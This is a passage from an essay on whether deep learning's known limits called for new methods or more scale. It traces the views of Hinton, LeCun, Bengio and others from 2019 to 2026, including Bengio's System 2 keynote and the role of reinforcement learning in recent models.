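Some researchers rejected the idea of a winter but agreed with the sceptics that current methods would not be enough. In 2019, Hinton told Communications of the ACM that deep learning scales, and Yann LeCun replied that its basic idea was not going away. But LeCun was frustrated when people asked whether more intelligent machines would require only larger versions of current methods. "We need new paradigms," he said. Yoshua Bengio added that current techniques had many years of industrial and scientific use ahead of them but were far from human-level AI.

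Someone who takes this position can accept most of the argument from self-driving cars and reject only its last step, the inference from a limit of today's method to a limit of AI.

That autumn, *AI Winter Sets In*, in the deeplearning.ai newsletter, reported that technical leaders said they were well aware of deep learning's shortcomings, and that new research was dedicated to overcoming them. The argument is that researchers know the limits and many able people are working on them, so new ideas will keep progress going.

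### What researchers thought was missing

Bengio (2019) gave the most detailed list of limits in *From System 1 Deep Learning to System 2 Deep Learning*, his keynote at NeurIPS, the field's main research conference. He was not replying to forecasts of a winter. On one slide, he asked "Just get a bigger brain?" and gave reasons for doubt: deep learning needs far more data than people do, relies on human-provided labels, and makes stupid errors. According to Coconote's transcript, *Exploration of System 2 Recognition in Artificial Intelligence*, he also disagreed with those who wanted to start afresh or return to classical AI, and thought researchers could extend deep learning instead.

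The title refers to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's two kinds of thinking. A driver uses System 1, which is fast and habitual, to take a familiar route home, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate, to follow directions through an unfamiliar city. Bengio thought deep learning was good at System 1 tasks and had to learn System 2 tasks such as reasoning and planning.

Bengio was especially concerned about situations that differ from the training data. The usual theory of machine learning assumes that a system will meet the same mix of cases in use as in training, and researchers often shuffle their data to make this true. Bengio quoted a colleague's remark that nature does not shuffle data. He also described an experiment on programs that answer questions about pictures. The programs failed completely when a question combined familiar concepts in a way not found in the training questions,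 although a person would not notice that the combination was new.

Bengio thought researchers already had a key part of the solution, a mechanism called attention. When a network with attention translates a French sentence into English, it gives each French word a weight each time it produces an English word, so the few relevant words have the most influence. In his keynote abstract, Bengio wrote that attention and progress in reinforcement learning were opening the way to reasoning and planning.

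Edward Grefenstette, of Facebook's AI research group, told the BBC in January 2020 that more data and computation had brought impressive advances, but that this approach was "not appropriate or scalable for every problem". He said more complex behaviour would require systems that learned from less data and generalised better.

Oskar von Stryk told AIhub that March that many people treated deep learning as the hammer for every problem and forgot that AI was much more than neural networks. He expected other approaches to receive much more attention in the coming years, and thought that combining them would be essential for self-driving cars. Tom Dietterich used the metaphor more kindly, saying that researchers had a new hammer and were trying it on everything because they did not know what it was good at. Von Stryk was largely right about cars, since Waymo combined learning with other methods,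 but elsewhere interest soon concentrated even more on one kind of neural network, the Transformer.

### From known limits to new ideas

These researchers identified real weaknesses, but it was harder to know which ones required a new method. LeCun said in the 2019 interview that researchers lacked "the basic scientific principles" for virtual assistants that could answer any question and help people in their daily lives. ChatGPT, which appeared about three years later, was recognisably that kind of assistant, though it often gave wrong answers. Its main principles, the Transformer and learning to predict the next word, were already known when LeCun spoke.

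Something similar happened to Grefenstette's demand for learning from less data. Researchers reduced the data needed for each new task, but they did so by using more data overall. GPT-3 could learn a task from a few examples in its instructions only because it had first trained on an enormous amount of text.

Many people were working on the problems and trying different approaches. Kahn (2019) reported in Fortune that NeurIPS had drawn more than 13,000 people and more than 1,400 papers that December. In *NeurIPS Grows Up* (2019), Andrew Ng regretted that the conference no longer focused on a handful of ideas. He was excited by self-supervised learning, while others were discussing causality or ways to train on medical data. This variety was useful because nobody could be sure which idea would matter most. LeCun thought that open publication also helped, since it kept any top group from getting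 more than a couple of months ahead on a topic.

But the conclusion does not follow from the number of researchers. LeCun himself recalled that people had "abandoned the whole idea of neural nets" between the mid-1990s and mid-2000s, despite evidence that they worked. Machine learning had plenty of able researchers during that decade, but most of them were working on other methods.

A larger field might even be worse at finding new ideas. Hinton complained to Wired in 2018 that a paper with a radically new idea had almost no chance of being accepted at a conference. A junior reviewer would not understand it, and an overworked senior reviewer would assume it was nonsense. Reviewers preferred papers with a table showing that the new method beat its rivals on standard datasets. Hinton blamed this partly on the field's rapid growth, which had left a few experienced researchers to judge the work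 of many young ones.

If he was right, adding researchers produces more small improvements but may make a breakthrough harder to publish. He probably exaggerated, since the paper that introduced the Transformer had passed review at the same conference in 2017, and a company can build on an idea without reviewers' approval. Still, his complaint is a serious objection to treating a crowded conference as evidence of new ideas.

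Hinton has since expressed mixed views on how much progress depends on particular people. Zhao (2025) reports his belief that AI would have arrived only a week or two later without him. That would mean progress does not depend on a few exceptional people, but it is hard to reconcile with the decade in which he was one of the few who kept working on neural networks. In June 2026 he told Scientific American that revolutionary innovations typically come from graduate students in well-informed groups at leading universities. He thought the American government was undermining that source by attacking universities and discouraging foreign students (Callaway, 2026).

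A good idea may also depend on something its inventor has not thought of. At a Financial Times event in London in November 2025, which The Singju Post transcribed, Hinton described a tiny language model he had trained in 1984 to predict the next word, using the same basic principles as today's models. Getting from that model to today's took forty years because researchers lacked the computing power and data, and they did not know at the time that this was the problem.

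Even if new ideas were certain to come, they might have come too late to prevent a winter. A breakthrough in fifteen years would not reassure investors who are prepared to wait only five. Bengio's remark that current techniques had years of useful application ahead partly answers this problem, because useful products could support the field in the meantime. But that is the argument from revenue, which would hold even if nobody had a new idea.

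### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics treated the same admissions as evidence for a winter. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* collects statements from Wired's report on NeurIPS 2019. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google compared the field to "the dog who caught the car" because deep learning had quickly solved some old problems but did not seem well suited to many that remained. Bengio said the machines learned in a very narrow way. Brendan Dixon, who wrote the Mind Matters article and had forecast a winter about a year earlier, concluded that researchers were admitting "that the end is near".

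People at the conference had admitted that current methods would not solve the remaining problems, but not that work on those problems would stop. Dixon acknowledged that they expected new techniques. He doubted those techniques on the grounds that only a mind can create a mind, an objection that would apply equally in any year.

Gary Marcus had a better case, since he had been warning about the limits of deep learning for years. He debated the best way forward with Bengio in December 2019. *DEBATE : Yoshua Bengio* lists Marcus's follow-up, "The Deep Learning Pivot", published on 26 December. He and the optimists now largely agreed about those limits. Marcus told the BBC that AI needed "real innovation" to go further, which is hard to distinguish from LeCun's call for new paradigms.

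### Scale or new ideas after 2020

On one reading of what produced the gains after 2020, the call for new methods was mistaken. GPT-3 was a much larger version of an existing kind of network, and it could do things that smaller ones could not. The Transformer dates from 2017 and attention from about 2014. Bengio's keynote also proposed more unusual designs, including networks of separate modules that interact only occasionally, but the leading language models did not come from those. Companies mostly made Transformers larger, trained them on more and better text, and got better models.

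The other reading is that the new methods arrived and people failed to recognise them. Models now work through a problem in steps before answering, which looks a lot like Bengio's System 2. They also search the web, run programs and carry out long tasks. Bengio said at the London event that people should stop calling them language models. He explained that they start as language models, but developers have made them into agents that take a sequence of steps to achieve something, and the technology is "not at all the same thing as what it was three years ago".

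Reinforcement learning is the strongest evidence for this second reading. A developer gives the model a problem whose answer a computer can check, such as a sum or a coding task. The model makes many attempts, and training makes the reasoning in the successful ones more likely. This training accounts for much of o3's lead over GPT-4o, whose pretraining loss was about the same.

Hinton had doubted this route in December 2018, when he told VentureBeat that the reward in reinforcement learning was too "wimpy" to train a network with millions or trillions of parameters, because it was only an occasional number showing that the system had done well. Researchers could make up for that with vast computation, but this did not appeal to him, and he thought they needed "better insights". He suggested a hierarchy of goals, as when a chief executive gives each vice president a target and rewards them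 for meeting it.

With language models, researchers got round the difficulty differently, by starting from a network that had already learned a great deal. Suppose a pretrained model solves a hard problem once in 20 attempts. In 64 attempts, it has a 96 per cent chance of at least one success to learn from. An untrained model that succeeds once in a million attempts will almost certainly get no reward in 64, and so will learn nothing. Reinforcement learning therefore added a lot, but only because scale had first produced a model that was sometimes right.

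A speaker at the World Science Festival went further and argued that most recent progress had come from things other than scale. His example was the "harness", the ordinary software around a model, with its loops, conditions and tools for running programs, which he called classical symbolic AI. Von Stryk had wanted combined approaches of this kind. But the model has to write a sensible program before the harness can run it, and a weak model with the same tools would achieve much less.

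Bengio's list from 2019 gives a more specific comparison.

| What Bengio found lacking | The position by 2026 |
|---|---|
| Learning from little data | Training still takes vast amounts, but a trained model can pick up many tasks from a few examples |
| Learning without human labels | Largely solved for text, where the next word is the label |
| Avoiding stupid errors | Much better, though the best models still misread pictures that people find easy |
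| Reasoning and planning | Very large gains, many of them from reinforcement learning |

Scale and self-supervised learning contributed most to the first two, and reinforcement learning contributed a great deal to the last. I therefore think the call for new methods was mostly wrong about the years up to ChatGPT and has looked better since. Even so, the methods added since then were rarely new in themselves. AlphaGo and OpenAI's *Dota 2* system had used reinforcement learning before 2020. The new step was applying it to a model that had already learned from much of the web.

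Bengio came closest to predicting this, since he named both attention and reinforcement learning as routes to reasoning. LeCun's phrase "new paradigms" is much harder to assess. He could hardly have been wrong if it covers any useful addition, but if it means only a replacement for today's language models, none has appeared yet, and the gains since 2020 came without one.

### Where LeCun, Bengio and Hinton stand now

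LeCun, who takes the stricter view, left Meta (formerly Facebook) and co-founded AMI Labs to develop "world models", which predict what will happen after an action so that a machine can plan. The idea is related to Piekniewski's 2018 proposal that a network should learn to predict what it perceives along with what it does. In April 2026, Brown University (2026) quoted LeCun as calling the industry's expectation that language models would reach human-level intelligence "complete BS". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* transcribes a talk in which he advised researchers not to work on such models and called for systems that can remember, plan and reason.

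The language models LeCun now rejects, though, are based on one of his earlier ideas, self-supervised learning. At the London event he recalled telling people in about 2016 or 2017 that learning from labels would not take them far enough and that they needed this method. He acknowledged that language models learn this way, and he now wants to apply it to video and other sensor data.

In *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, Dina (2026) reports his argument that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. Grefenstette wanted machines to learn from less data, whereas the comparison with a child, who has seen more than ChatGPT has read, supports giving them more data of another kind.

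LeCun still cites self-driving cars as evidence of AI's limits. According to IT之家's *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界* (2026), he told an audience in Seoul in October that nobody had yet built a level-five car, one that can drive itself anywhere, although any teenager can learn to drive with a few hours of practice. He accepted that language models were very good at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, but said most real-world information was not predictable. French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE* (2026) quotes him calling the models "completely useless, essentially" for signals such as video or data from industrial sensors.

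The contrast between mathematics and driving is real, and the models' trouble with easy pictures supports LeCun. "Completely useless" is too strong, since the best models answer most questions about such pictures correctly. The absence of level-five cars is also weaker evidence than he suggests, because a car that can drive anywhere must be extremely reliable as well as understand what it sees. The important difference from 2018 is that LeCun infers only that AI needs another method, not that all of AI is about to stall.

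Bengio is more uncertain. In London he said that the trends were clear across many benchmarks, but that past success did not guarantee future success, and that there would be financial consequences if expectations were not met. The Singju Post seems to have swapped him and LeCun near the end of its transcript, so Bengio probably made the forecast printed under LeCun's name, that AI could do an employee's work in engineering tasks within about five years if the growth in how far ahead it can plan continues. The same speaker warned against making big claims, because many futures were possible. The transcript also attributes to Bengio a prediction that a new paradigm would take five to ten years, which sounds much more like LeCun.

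Hinton now has the most confidence in current methods. In 2018 he told VentureBeat that the AI of the future would be very helpful but was "not going to replace you". By December 2025 he expected AI to improve further in 2026 and become able to replace many more jobs (Ma, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*). He thinks language models need not run out of things to learn, because a model can reason from its beliefs to a conclusion that contradicts another of them, which shows that something needs correcting (Fortune, 2026). He compared this to AlphaGo, which surpassed human experts once it started generating its own training data. The comparison works best in mathematics, where a proof can be checked. In other subjects, a model that finds two of its beliefs in conflict may correct the wrong one.

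Hinton has also used AI as a research assistant. 虎嗅网's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises an interview in which he described discussing a thirty-year-old idea for an algorithm with GPT. Within minutes, the model designed an experiment, ran the code and returned results, work that would once have taken a week. Hinton still relied on his decades of experience to choose the problem and judge what the results meant. If such help becomes common, researchers could test many more unusual ideas without hiring anyone, which would strengthen the old argument that many able people were working on the limits.

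Others have moved towards LeCun's view. In 2018, Ilya Sutskever argued that the growth of computing power was a reason to take AGI seriously. By 2025 he thought AI would probably need new architectures and ways of learning, according to Bytepawn's *What Ilya Sutskever, Satya Nadella, and Sam Altman think about AI progress*. His company, Safe Superintelligence, aims to find them. Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough* lists world models, pure reinforcement learning and combinations of neural networks with symbolic AI among the alternatives.

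LeCun's views on AI investment have begun to sound more like those of the 2018 forecasters. In London he said that language models had enough useful applications to justify the investment, but that the belief they would reach human-level intelligence was a bubble. By June 2026 he was warning of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raised their prices, according to *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (Constantin, 2026). He has a financial interest, having raised about a billion dollars for a rival approach. His funding suggests that investors can lose faith in one method and still pay for another, but he raised it during a boom, and they might be less generous after a crash.
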